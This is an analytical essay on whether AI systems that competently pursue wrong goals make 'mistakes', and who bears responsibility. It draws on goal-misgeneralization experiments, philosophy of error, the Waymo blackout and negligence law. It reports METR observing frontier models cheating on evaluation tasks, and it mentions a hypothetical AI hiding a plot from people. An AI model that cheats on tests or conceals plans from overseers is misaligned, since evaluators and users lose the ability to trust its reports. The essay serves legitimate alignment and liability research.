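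A more serious doubt concerns the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can often make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can support more. If so, the answers from longer attempts would vary more whichever model produced them, and the result would reflect the questions rather than the model. The critique doesn't show that this happened, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

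### Consistent errors without a goal

For questions of blame, the study's most important step is to equate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. However, either can occur without the other.

Suppose two robots should each go to corner A of a square yard. The first pursues no goal and gets stuck in corner C on every run. The second has learned to follow people, who wander off to B, C or D equally often. It pursues a single wrong goal well, yet it ends up in different corners. If we score the final corner by squared error, the total error is 2 for both robots. The stuck robot's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The follower's squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is one third. The measure therefore wrongly rates the robot that pursues a goal as more incoherent than the one that pursues nothing.

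The follower is plausible, because the sphere-visiting agent from the last section had learned to follow its partner and would also follow one that moved at random.

The study itself includes a case similar to the stuck robot. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, here a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks then had to take those steps using their own predictions. After a certain point, the smaller networks could no longer follow the right path and stagnated, which reduced their variance. RobertM seems right to object that bias caused by a lack of ability isn't evidence of a tendency to pursue something else.

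Pursuing a goal skillfully can even require varied behavior. As a commenter on RobertM's post noted, the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses "rock" will soon lose to an attentive opponent.

Still, there is a decent argument for treating consistency as evidence. Another commenter reasoned that a highly capable system with a wrong objective would usually find the best way to achieve it and use that method every time. If it changed objectives each time, it would keep undoing its own work. Mere mistakes need not be consistent in this way. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against a competently pursued wrong goal, provided that the system is capable and that randomness wouldn't help it. A repeated error is much weaker evidence for a wrong goal, because simple machines often get stuck in the same place.

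An investigator can learn more by changing something between runs. They could start the robot from the other side of the yard, or put a box in its way, and see whether it still gets to corner C. A system with a goal tends to reach the same result by new routes, while one that is stuck or repeating a habit usually doesn't.

Even a well-designed set of runs may leave several kinds of failure under one label. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the errors the hot mess paper calls incoherent include at least three kinds, with different causes and remedies. Describing a model as "confused" may therefore reveal little about why it failed or how to fix it.

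### Cases that resist sorting

The choice between a red line and a yellow gem, described in the last section, comes from Langosco and colleagues. Their agent had also learned to find a yellow line in a maze. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line lay on the only route to the gem. Occasionally it got stuck in a corner.

The agent clearly had skill, and its preference for yellow is easy to describe as a goal, but whether it did anything wrong depends on what its designers wanted. It misgeneralized its goal if they wanted lines, but did well if they wanted yellow things. The agent's training never separated the two, and the researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". So an investigator who has to show bad behavior needs evidence of what the designers intended, preferably from before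 the accident, because a company could otherwise decide afterwards that it had wanted whatever its product did.

Another of their agents moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

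This looks like a competently pursued wrong goal, but it does little harm, because the agent could still open every chest, only later than necessary. Sometimes, though, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened. It was apparently still pursuing keys and had mistaken the display for part of the maze. The worst outcome therefore came from a wrong goal combined with a confusion about the display.

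Like many systems trained by reward, the agent in the coin game has two parts that learn together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor chooses moves and learns from those estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without the coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, but they were much higher at the end of a level, where the coin had always been in training.

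The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by them should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent continued right through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, while the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

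A learned goal is the goal that best describes what a system does, so the agent's goal here is the actor's. By the critic's estimates, however, going through the wall was a mistake. Two investigators could agree on every fact about this agent and still disagree about whether it missed its own goal or pursued a different one. They also could not have noticed the discrepancy until someone thought of changing the wall, because in ordinary levels the actor goes to the end and the critic assigns high value to doing so.

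The language model InstructGPT gave a would-be shoplifter detailed advice. Its answer was fluent, informative and harmful, so its behavior fits all of Shah's criteria for goal misgeneralization. But Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible example, because it is unclear what the model's raters would have preferred. We can't tell from behavior alone whether a model's training feedback was correct, even if the behavior shows that the model was competent.

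Their comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model OpenAI developed it from, shows how easily an observer can miss competence. Asked the same question about stealing from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced four more questions, including how to get away with murder and how to get an ex-girlfriend back. These were useless as an answer, but GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and one question in a list is often followed by others. An observer who assumed that it was trying to answer would have mistaken a reasonable continuation for confusion.

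### When both failures are present

The researcher Rose Hadshar objects that real cases often mix both failures. One example, even in a simple game, is the agent that tried to collect its own display of keys. A third possible explanation for an accident with a commercial system is that the system pursued the right goal but acted on a false belief.

One reply is to classify each part of an episode separately. Collecting surplus keys results from the wrong goal, and grabbing at the display results from the confusion. This works when the failures happen one after the other and each is separately visible in the record.

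We can also treat a wrong goal as a matter of degree. In Shah's experiment with monsters and shields, the agent earned points by collecting apples. It trained only on 25-step episodes, with monsters nearly always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it didn't ignore the apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere in the middle of a spectrum from wanting shields only when there are monsters to always wanting them.

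To assign blame, it is perhaps most useful to ask which repair would have prevented the harm. Suppose the delivery robot heads for an open front step in the rain, slips, and drops a box of medicine into a puddle. With a better grip, it would have left the box on the step, where the rain would have ruined it anyway, so the slip made no difference. If a small roof had covered the step, the slip would have ruined the medicine, and the robot's habit of using front steps would have been harmless that day.

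Often, however, this has to remain a thought experiment. In a network with no separate part for its goal, engineers may be unable to repair the skill without changing the goal. And in some accidents either repair would have been enough, so both failures contributed. Hadshar's objection therefore counts against any rule that first assigns each accident to one kind and then uses that label to decide blame, though it doesn't make the distinction useless.

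### Scoring a model that cheats

Such labels also affect how capable a system appears. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR has observed recent frontier models cheating on some of its tasks, and a model's time horizon is longer if those runs count as successes rather than failures.

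Neither way of scoring a cheating run is obviously right. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may have been able to do it honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it avoided. A retraining test would help, because if a little tuning stopped the cheating and the model then completed the same tasks, the score that counts cheating as failure would understate the model's ability.

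Such cheating is goal misgeneralization if training consistently rewarded honest solutions and the model still learned to aim for a passing score. If some training tasks also rewarded cheating, it is specification gaming. A record of the cheating runs would look the same in either case.

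## Is competent pursuit of a wrong goal a mistake?

Even if the investigator finds that the delivery robot's accident with the medicine is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, that doesn't settle whether the robot made a mistake. People readily forgive mistakes, so anyone who wants to excuse Monday's circling in the junction but condemn Tuesday's delivery needs a reason to think that only Monday's accident was a mistake.

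### The argument that the system makes no mistake

The argument is short:

1. A mistake is a failure by a standard that the agent acts on.
2. The system acts on its learned goal.
3. By that goal, the system succeeds.
4. So the system makes no mistake, and the fault lies in how people made it.

We judge whether a person has made a mistake by what they were trying to do. A burglar who gets away with the silver has done wrong, but we wouldn't call the burglary a mistake just because the owner wanted to keep the silver. He would have made a mistake if he had taken silver-plated pieces, thinking they were solid silver.

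The claim about standards holds even for a new clerk who files invoices by date when the firm wanted them filed by customer. He has made a mistake by a standard he had never heard of, but he was trying to file them as the firm wanted, and he'll probably apologize and start again when someone tells him. He already accepted the firm's wishes as his standard, though he was wrong about what they were. The burglar doesn't accept the owner's wishes at all. The question, then, is whether the robot is more like the clerk or the burglar.

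### Anscombe's shopping list

In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if the shopper's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes this contrast as one of "direction of fit". The detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket.

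A system that misgeneralizes its goal is like a shopper who buys exactly what is on his list when the list is wrong. If someone wrote "margarine" but meant "butter", the mistake was made by whoever wrote the list, not by the shopper. A capability failure is more like the shopper bringing home margarine when butter was on the list.

Neither comparison quite holds. The man with the margarine was at least shopping, while the robot that circled in the junction showed no sign of pursuing any goal. By Langosco's definition, a failure is one of capability exactly when the behavior is better explained without a goal. But if a mistake is a failure by a standard the agent acts on, and the circling robot was not acting on one, then the circling was not a mistake either. The argument was supposed to separate Tuesday from Monday, but it implies that the robot made no mistake on either day. A defender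 could answer that the robot had been delivering a parcel a minute earlier and that this goal still supplies the standard. That seems reasonable, but it allows a standard to apply to a system that is no longer acting on it, which is hard to reconcile with the argument.

The comparison with a wrong list has a worse problem, because a learned goal is by definition the goal that best describes what the system does. Observers infer it from the robot's behavior, so it corresponds to the detective's list. If the robot started leaving parcels on window sills, we would conclude that we had misdescribed its goal and revise the description. If we say that the system "acts on" its learned goal, we treat this description as though it were a list the robot had been following.

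The robot's success also shows rather little, because Shah and colleagues count something as a learned goal only if the system does nearly as well as possible at it. A system with a learned goal will therefore nearly always succeed at it. The robot can still slip now and then, for instance by dropping a box on the way to the step, but it could hardly fail at its learned goal week after week, because we would soon attribute a different goal to it.

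The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not be troubled by this. His "intentional stance" is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He thinks that if this works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the thing really has the goal, and that this is true of people as well as robots.

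One can disagree with Dennett and still think that some systems do more than fit a description. Suppose a robot finds a bicycle across the path to the step, goes round it, picks up the parcel it dropped on the way and sets the parcel down where it was heading. Like the shopper correcting his basket, the robot is changing the world to match something, and calling that its goal is more than an observer's convenience. The agent that followed a misleading partner around obstacles also kept correcting its course, whereas a robot that merely repeats a fixed sequence of turns makes no such corrections. A system can therefore act on its learned goal in a fairly full sense, but to show this an investigator needs evidence of such corrections, not just a good fit between the goal and the record.

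### Austin's two donkeys

Harm that nobody intended can be done by mistake or by accident. J. L. Austin illustrates the difference with an example that *Responsibility for mistakes* (Cowley, 2013) quotes in full. Your donkey and your neighbor's graze in the same field. You take a dislike to yours, aim carefully and shoot, then find that the dead animal is your neighbor's. On another occasion you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and your neighbor's falls. Austin asks what you should tell your neighbor. The usual answer is that you shot the first donkey by mistake and the second by accident. In the first case you took one donkey for the other, while in the second you had the right target but something went wrong between the aim and the result.

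This test gives the opposite of the classification the common view depends on. Goal misgeneralization looks more like the mistake, because the robot was in full control and the parcel went exactly where the robot was taking it, just as the bullet went exactly where you pointed the gun. The circling in the junction looks more like the accident, because the robot lost control of the outcome.

The resemblance is only partial. When you shot the wrong donkey, you had the right goal, to shoot your own, but a false belief about which animal was which, and you were horrified to see whose you had shot. To match the robot, we need a third shooting, in which you aim at the neighbor's donkey because it's the neighbor's, and hit it. That is neither a mistake nor an accident. Tuesday's delivery is like the first shooting if the robot took the step for a safe place, and like the third if the step itself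 was its goal. So the comparison doesn't settle the argument, but it suggests looking at what happens when the agent learns the truth.

Confusion doesn't match accident perfectly either. In the second shooting, the animals moved, and your eyesight wasn't at fault. On Monday nothing moved, but the camera image was strange and the robot's network responded badly to it, perhaps by treating a reflection as the edge of the road. That would be taking one thing for another, so the circling might also be a mistake.

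We may not be able to rely so heavily on ordinary usage anyway. Rudrum (2013) argues in *Shooting a donkey* that Austin's distinctions do not always hold up as oppositions. He tests the one between accident and mistake on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the rest of the plot, and finds that the events both challenge and vindicate it. The choice of word also matters little to the neighbor, whom you would presumably have to compensate for the donkey in either case. Cowley treats both accidents and mistakes as cases in which you plainly caused the harm but deny full moral responsibility, and then asks what responsibility you still have.

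### What the frog was snapping at

Whether the robot failed depends on what counts as success for it. Philosophers have long argued about a simpler case, in which a frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past its eyes. In a pond these are nearly always flies, but if an experimenter flicks lead pellets past the frog, it swallows those too. The frog is in error about the pellet if its visual signal stands for "fly", but right, and merely unlucky, if the signal stands for "small dark moving thing".

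The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously decide between these. Natural selection favored frogs that snapped at flies, but since nearly all the small dark moving things around them were flies, it equally favored frogs that snapped at small dark moving things. A frog's survival depends on how many flies it eats, whether it snaps at them as flies or as small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection against theories that derive meaning from biological function.

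Three philosophers propose different standards for what counts as a mistake. They were writing about what mental states represent, but the same question arises for the goals of trained systems.

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal. The frog's digestive system can use the catch only if it is food, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought them food. So the signal's job is to occur when food is present. The frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet, even though its eye is working as it always has.

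On Fodor's own theory, the standard is set by the connection that the others depend on. If small dark moving things stopped setting off the snap, flies would stop too, because they set it off only by being small, dark and moving. But if flies stopped setting it off, perhaps because they had all turned white, other small dark moving things would still do so. The response to flies depends on the response to small dark moving things and not the other way round, so the standard is "small dark moving thing" and snapping at the pellet is not an error.

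Fred Dretske thought there may be no answer to whether very simple creatures make mistakes of this kind. His main example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets and swims along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes it north and downward, away from oxygen-rich surface water, which would kill it. If it is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets lead it up to the surface, where it dies. This is very close to goal misgeneralization, because the bacterium swims as competently as ever. We could say that its magnets wrongly indicated where the oxygen was, or that they correctly indicated magnetic north. Dretske saw no good reason to choose the first description while the creature has only one fixed route to what it needs. The case for the first description is stronger when a creature can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new signs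 of it. Those signs may have nothing else in common, so the thing they are signs of is a better candidate for the standard by which to judge mistakes.

Fodor's test supports the argument that the robot made no mistake. The robot goes to front steps whether they are dry or wet, and to dry places only if they are front steps, so the standard for judging it is whether it reached the step. On Dretske's account, there may be no fact of the matter about whether it made a mistake, at least for a robot with one crude cue for where parcels go. Millikan's approach suggests that it did make one. The program awarded points all summer because parcels arrived in good condition, so the policy's purpose is to deliver them in good condition, and the robot failed to do that on Tuesday.

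### Can training history choose between two goals?

Millikan's answer appeals to history, and a trained system has an unusually well-documented history. Its training, however, contains less than one might hope. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each delivery changes the policy's adjustable parameters θ by

change in θ = α · r · ∇ log p(τ | θ)

Here τ is the record of the delivery, r is the number of points it earned, α is a small step size, and ∇ log p(τ | θ) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that record more likely. The designers' wishes affect this formula only through r. If every delivery the robot made that summer would have earned the same r under "keep the parcel in good condition" as under "put the parcel on the front step", then training for either goal would have made the same changes and produced the same robot. The rewards the robot received therefore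 cannot show which goal it was trained for.

A follower of Millikan can reply that the history includes why the points were awarded, not only how many. Elliott Sober gives the example of a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selected them for their size, since a small red ball would also get through. The reward program likewise checked the parcel's condition, as anyone can see by reading it, so a wet parcel would have scored zero. The frog case lacks this evidence because the frog's ancestors were not selected by a written scoring rule.

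The reply works for the delivery robot, but it makes "mistake" a description of the robot's origins. The second delivery company's program gave a point for any parcel on the front step, and its robot could match the first company's in every parameter. When both leave medicine in the rain, only the first has made a mistake, although the robots and what they did are identical. That isn't absurd, since two identical keys can be for different locks, but it means that nobody could discover the mistake by examining the robot.

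In other cases, the training history gives no further information about which goal is right. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They had seen neither object in training, so neither choice had a score until somebody assigned one. Some rival goals also earn the same reward in every possible delivery, wet or dry. As long as the program works properly, this is true of "deliver the parcel in good condition" and "make the program award a point", so a test like painting a ball red can't distinguish them.

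### The designer's intention as the standard

A simpler suggestion is to judge an artifact by what its designer meant it to do. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, and we can know this without a theory of its goals. By this standard, the robot failed on Tuesday because the company meant it to keep parcels dry.

This is surely right about the failure, but it is less clear that it makes the failure a mistake. The slow clock shows the wrong time, but it hasn't misjudged the hour. We call it defective and take it back to the maker. If the delivery robot is like the clock, the designer's intention gives us a reason to say that something is wrong with the robot. That is consistent with the argument, which was only that the robot hadn't failed by a standard it was acting on.

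If we use intentions as the standard, we also have to say whose, because the people involved may want different things. The courier firm may want quick deliveries, the developer may want good scores, and the customer may want dry medicine. If the firm uses the robot to carry hot soup, a purpose the developer never had, spilling a bowl is a failure by the firm's standard but not by the developer's.

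### Both failures as wrong inferences

On a rival view, the robot made the same sort of error on both days. Training gives a learner a limited set of examples, which it has to extend to cases it has not seen. On Monday the robot wrongly applied what it had learned about steering on dry asphalt to wet asphalt. On Tuesday it wrongly extended what it had learned about where parcels go. Both of the rules it had inferred were false in October, so if we call what it did on Monday a mistake, we should say the same of Tuesday.

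Probability theory makes the parallel exact. For two candidate rules h₁ and h₂ and training data D,

p(h₁ | D) / p(h₂ | D) = [p(D | h₁) / p(D | h₂)] × [p(h₁) / p(h₂)]

When both rules fit the data equally well, the middle ratio is 1, so the data don't change the learner's initial leaning toward one rule or the other. The formula is the same whether the rules concern how tyres grip or what a delivery is for. Few trained systems literally perform this calculation, but it describes their position fairly well.

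If the robot's goal is a wrong inference, though, contrary evidence ought to correct it. Suppose the robot can see its points while in use and weighs two hypotheses, that leaving parcels on steps earns points and that keeping them dry does, starting with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of steps. A parcel left on the step in the rain scores zero. That score has a probability of 0.05 if steps earn points, since it would have to be a glitch, and 0.95 if dryness does. After one zero, the odds in favor of steps fall to about 5 to 1. After two they are nearly 4 to 1 against, and after three about 69 to 1 against, so even a reasoner that began almost certain of the steps hypothesis would have given it up.

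If the robot still leaves parcels on wet steps after fifty zeros, it is not behaving like an honest reasoner with too little data. The agent that followed the anti-expert behaved similarly, since it kept following even though it could observe its penalties. This seems to count heavily against the inference view.

Its defenders can reasonably reply that the inference took place only during training. Many systems have fixed parameters after release, so later evidence can change what they do only if they learned in training to use such evidence. The agent paired with the anti-expert had never encountered a bad partner in training, so it had never needed to use the penalties. On this account, it ignored them because it lacked a skill, and the persistence of the error is not evidence about its goals.

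We could test the reply by checking whether the robot shows the same skill in other tasks. Suppose the delivery robot closes its own battery cover when it rains, and avoids a street after losing points there. Then it can detect rain and learn from lost points, so its failure to do either for parcels is harder to explain by incapacity. If it never changes its behavior in response to points, the inference view is still possible.

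If a line has to go somewhere, I would draw it at the end of training. But the learning process doesn't quite deserve the word "mistake" either. Its conclusion was false but not careless, because two rules fitted equally well and no evidence counted against the one it selected.

A finished system that pursues the wrong goal differs from one that has its facts wrong in whether correction gives it a reason to change. The clerk who learns that the firm files by customer has a reason to change, because he was trying to do what the firm wanted. If a system's goal really is to put parcels on steps, that goal gives it no reason to change when it learns that customers hate this.

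### Christiano and Dai on trying and failing

Paul Christiano, who drew the early distinction between benign and malign failures, builds this difference into his definition of AI alignment. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Such an AI can still make mistakes, including catastrophic ones and moral errors that a philosophically sophisticated person would avoid.

In an online exchange, the computer scientist Wei Dai pressed Christiano on mindcrime, in which an AI runs simulations so detailed that the simulated beings suffer. Christiano answered that if the AI does this because it has failed to work out that its user would object, it is trying to do what the user wants but making a moral error, so this isn't a failure of alignment. He contrasted it with an AI that plots to kill everyone and hides the plot because it knows that people don't want this.

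Dai found this use of "trying" unintuitive, because an AI that commits mindcrimes seems to be trying to do something he doesn't want. Christiano agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and said he meant it *de dicto* rather than *de re*. A waiter who mishears your order for soup and brings fish is trying, *de dicto*, to bring what you ordered, because that is how he would describe his aim. *De re*, he is trying to bring fish, which you didn't order.

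The distinction clearly separates two imaginary delivery robots that both leave medicine on a wet step. One is trying to do what customers want and wrongly believes they want parcels on the step. The other's only goal is to get parcels onto steps. If both are told that customers want dry parcels, only the first should change its behavior. So by Christiano's test, only the first made a mistake, as the waiter did.

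Dai's main objection was that he could not tell which errors in learning values would make an AI misaligned. He imagined an AI that uses a hand-written algorithm to infer what its user wants, which generally works but misses the user's objection to mindcrime. Christiano would apparently count that AI as aligned. But such errors vary in type and degree, and Dai thought that some must be bad enough that the AI is no longer trying to do what the user wants.

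A false belief could turn into a different aim gradually, with no single step at which the change happens. Suppose the first robot finds out what customers want by counting complaints within an hour of delivery. Most people are at work then, so it receives few complaints about wet parcels and carries on. Suppose it then comes to treat a lack of complaints as what "wanting" means, and starts delivering when nobody is home. It might still describe its aim as doing what customers want, but correcting it no longer changes what it does, and it behaves much like a robot with a wrong goal.

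Christiano largely conceded the vagueness. He had no formal definition, and thought there might be no sharp division between success and failure. But he argued that any usable definition has to allow for some moral errors, because no AI will know everything relevant about our preferences. Dai suggested measuring alignment by how much of the achievable value an AI would realize with unlimited computing power. Christiano replied that this measure gives no information about how the system behaves in the real world. It would also make irrelevant any errors that come from an imperfect model of the user, which seem extremely important in practice.

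Another participant wanted "alignment" to cover more than what a system is trying to do. Developers can't foresee every failure, so on this view an aligned system should fail gracefully, and a moral error by its developers should not automatically lead to catastrophe. Christiano preferred to reserve the term for the narrower problem of what the system is trying to do.

His definition works best for systems whose beliefs can change while their goals stay the same. A small network may not have separate beliefs and goals. Millikan describes the honeybee's dance as a signal that both reports where the nectar is and sends other bees there, and she doubts that a bee following it first forms a belief and then consults a desire. If a single state in the delivery robot's network both registers a step and starts the unloading, it may be pointless to ask whether Tuesday's error was in the robot's beliefs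 or its goals.

### Who answers for the harm

If a system that competently pursues a wrong goal makes no mistake, responsibility passes to its developers. This doesn't show that they are to blame, because developers can take great care and still build something faulty, and the argument doesn't show whether they should have found the fault. The argument also doesn't excuse Monday's accident, since a robot that has lost all direction isn't failing by a standard it acts on either.

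Taking the designer's intention as the standard also makes the developer responsible, but allows for exceptions. If the courier firm used the robot for a purpose the developer had ruled out, and the robot failed at it, the firm should answer for choosing that purpose. The law has its own tests for whether such a fault also counts as a defect.

On the inference view, whoever chose the examples must explain why none included rain, and this is true for both accidents. That is a problem for the common view, because it leaves no difference in blame between the capability failure and the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Both accidents could also be excusable, if a careful developer could not have known that the missing examples mattered.

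Christiano's distinction spreads responsibility more widely. When a system is trying to help and gets something wrong, we can ask who gave it a decision it was not competent to make, and the answer may well be the firm that deployed it. If the system was never trying to do what people wanted, the first questions are for the developer, although better supervision might have limited the damage. Responsibility will probably be hardest to assign in the cases in between, where a poor method of learning what people want has gradually become a goal of its own.

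None of these views excuses the company merely because its robot made a mistake.

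## When a confused failure is excusable

The company could still try to defend itself over Monday's accident, in which the robot circled in a junction and a cyclist broke a wrist. Its best defense would make three claims:

1. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the conditions that confused the robot.
2. No reasonable precaution would have prevented the failure.
3. The robot was not working against anyone, so the harm fell where it did by bad luck.

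Negligence cases depend on the first two. The third comes from AI safety research, where it is a common reason to worry less about confusion than about wrong goals.

### Why some confusion will remain

Christiano did not think developers had to eliminate every benign failure, since confusion is catastrophic only when the situation is already dangerous. He also thought they couldn't, partly because the world contains far more situations than any test. In his example, finding the Nth way to make a system fail takes 2^N seconds, so the tenth takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. A thousand robots on the street accumulate 34 years of running time in under two weeks, so they may well run into failures that no tester had time to find.

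This arithmetic applies to wrong goals too, but Christiano was more hopeful about those because engineers might be able to spot them inside a network. A network becomes skillful only through practice, so skillful pursuit of a wrong goal has to rely on parts of the network that were active in training, when engineers could have watched them. Confusion can come from parts that did almost nothing in training. He warned that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

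Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence".

These are decent reasons to expect some confusion from any trained system, but they don't excuse a particular accident. Hospitals can't prevent every infection, but a surgeon who causes one by not washing her hands is still responsible for it.

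### Robotaxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

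Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its paid rides, Waymo (2026) described what happened on a day when signals went dark. Some were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

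The fleet kept much of its competence. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 percent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

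A system that depends on a queue can seem to work well for hours and then fail quickly. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. Suppose each request takes one worker two minutes, so 70 workers can answer 35 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long, but at 45 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait more than eight minutes.

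The city's account is more critical. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), writing also for the police, fire and emergency departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency adds that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage in its records.

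Reports differ about the cause. CBS News said that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo's filing describes only a backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The blackout is therefore only partly a case of capability failure. Each stopped car did roughly what its designers intended by stopping and asking for help. But the service as a whole, including the remote workers, could not handle the changed conditions, and nothing in these accounts suggests a wrong goal.

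### Unforeseeable, or merely unprepared for

Waymo told the commission that the outage was "a novel challenge", and the company had presumably never had so many cars among so many dark signals. But it had also written that its confirmation requests worked well "during smaller outages", so it knew that power cuts happen and that its cars ask for help during them.

Others had anticipated more than that. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He notes that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport. He and Matt Wansley had also called for planning for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. San Francisco's agencies told the commission that widespread outages and earthquakes "will happen", whether companies call them edge cases or novel challenges.

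*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes an American case about how precisely a defendant must be able to foresee an accident to be liable for it. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat hiding in one of the machines ran out with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because anyone should expect that using gasoline near a flame could cause an explosion.

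Rane applies this to AI. If developers know that a type of model sometimes behaves erratically, then erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk of deploying it, whatever form it takes. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but every trained system may do something strange in new conditions. If foreseeing "something strange" is enough, no confused failure will ever count as unforeseeable.

A reasonable compromise is to expect precautions that match what the developer can foresee. A developer that can foresee only that something will go wrong can hardly train for every possibility, but it can take precautions that help whatever happens, such as starting with a small fleet, keeping speeds low and staffing a phone line. If it can foresee a specific condition, such as rain, it should also test in that condition.

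By this standard, Waymo's worst failure was probably its hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A working hotline would have helped whether the cause was a blackout, an earthquake or a software fault. Waymo also had warning, since the city says dispatchers had similar trouble in June 2025 and that the company dealt with it only after the mayor texted. At a later City Hall hearing, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps.

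Some failures are excusable because the company could not reasonably have foreseen the conditions that caused them. For example, a delivery robot that has passed tests in rain, snow and glare might turn into a street that an artist covered in mirrored film overnight, and begin to circle at walking pace. It knocks over a bicycle before a passer-by presses its stop button. The company answers the phone at once and recalls its other robots. It owes the bicycle's owner an apology and perhaps a new wheel, but it would be hard to say what it should have done differently.

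### How much care is enough

The second claim in the company's defense is about precautions. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. A reasonable person is not the same as an average person, who, as Rane points out, may occasionally text while driving.

Courts also don't lower the standard to suit the defendant. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land, and his neighbor repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He said he would chance it. The haystack burned down the neighbor's property, and the man argued that he had not been intelligent enough to know better. The court ordered him to pay. Rane concludes that a developer can't excuse an AI system's errors by saying that such systems are known to be erratic.

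A widely taught way to decide whether someone owed a precaution comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he considered a barge that had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore. The owner should have kept someone on board, on Hand's reasoning, if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Most precautions reduce the probability of an accident without eliminating it, so P is better read as the size of that reduction.

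Suppose that 100 delivery robots would cause an average of 0.05 serious injuries in a wet season, that a week of wet-weather tests would reduce this to 0.01, and that the average loss per injury is $600,000. The tests would reduce the expected loss by 0.04 × $600,000, or $24,000. If they cost $20,000, the company is obliged to run them. The tests cost the same for any number of robots, so whether the company is obliged to run them depends on the size of its fleet.

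| Robots in the fleet | Expected loss the tests prevent | Cost of the tests | Does the company owe them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $12,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 100 | $24,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 | $480,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

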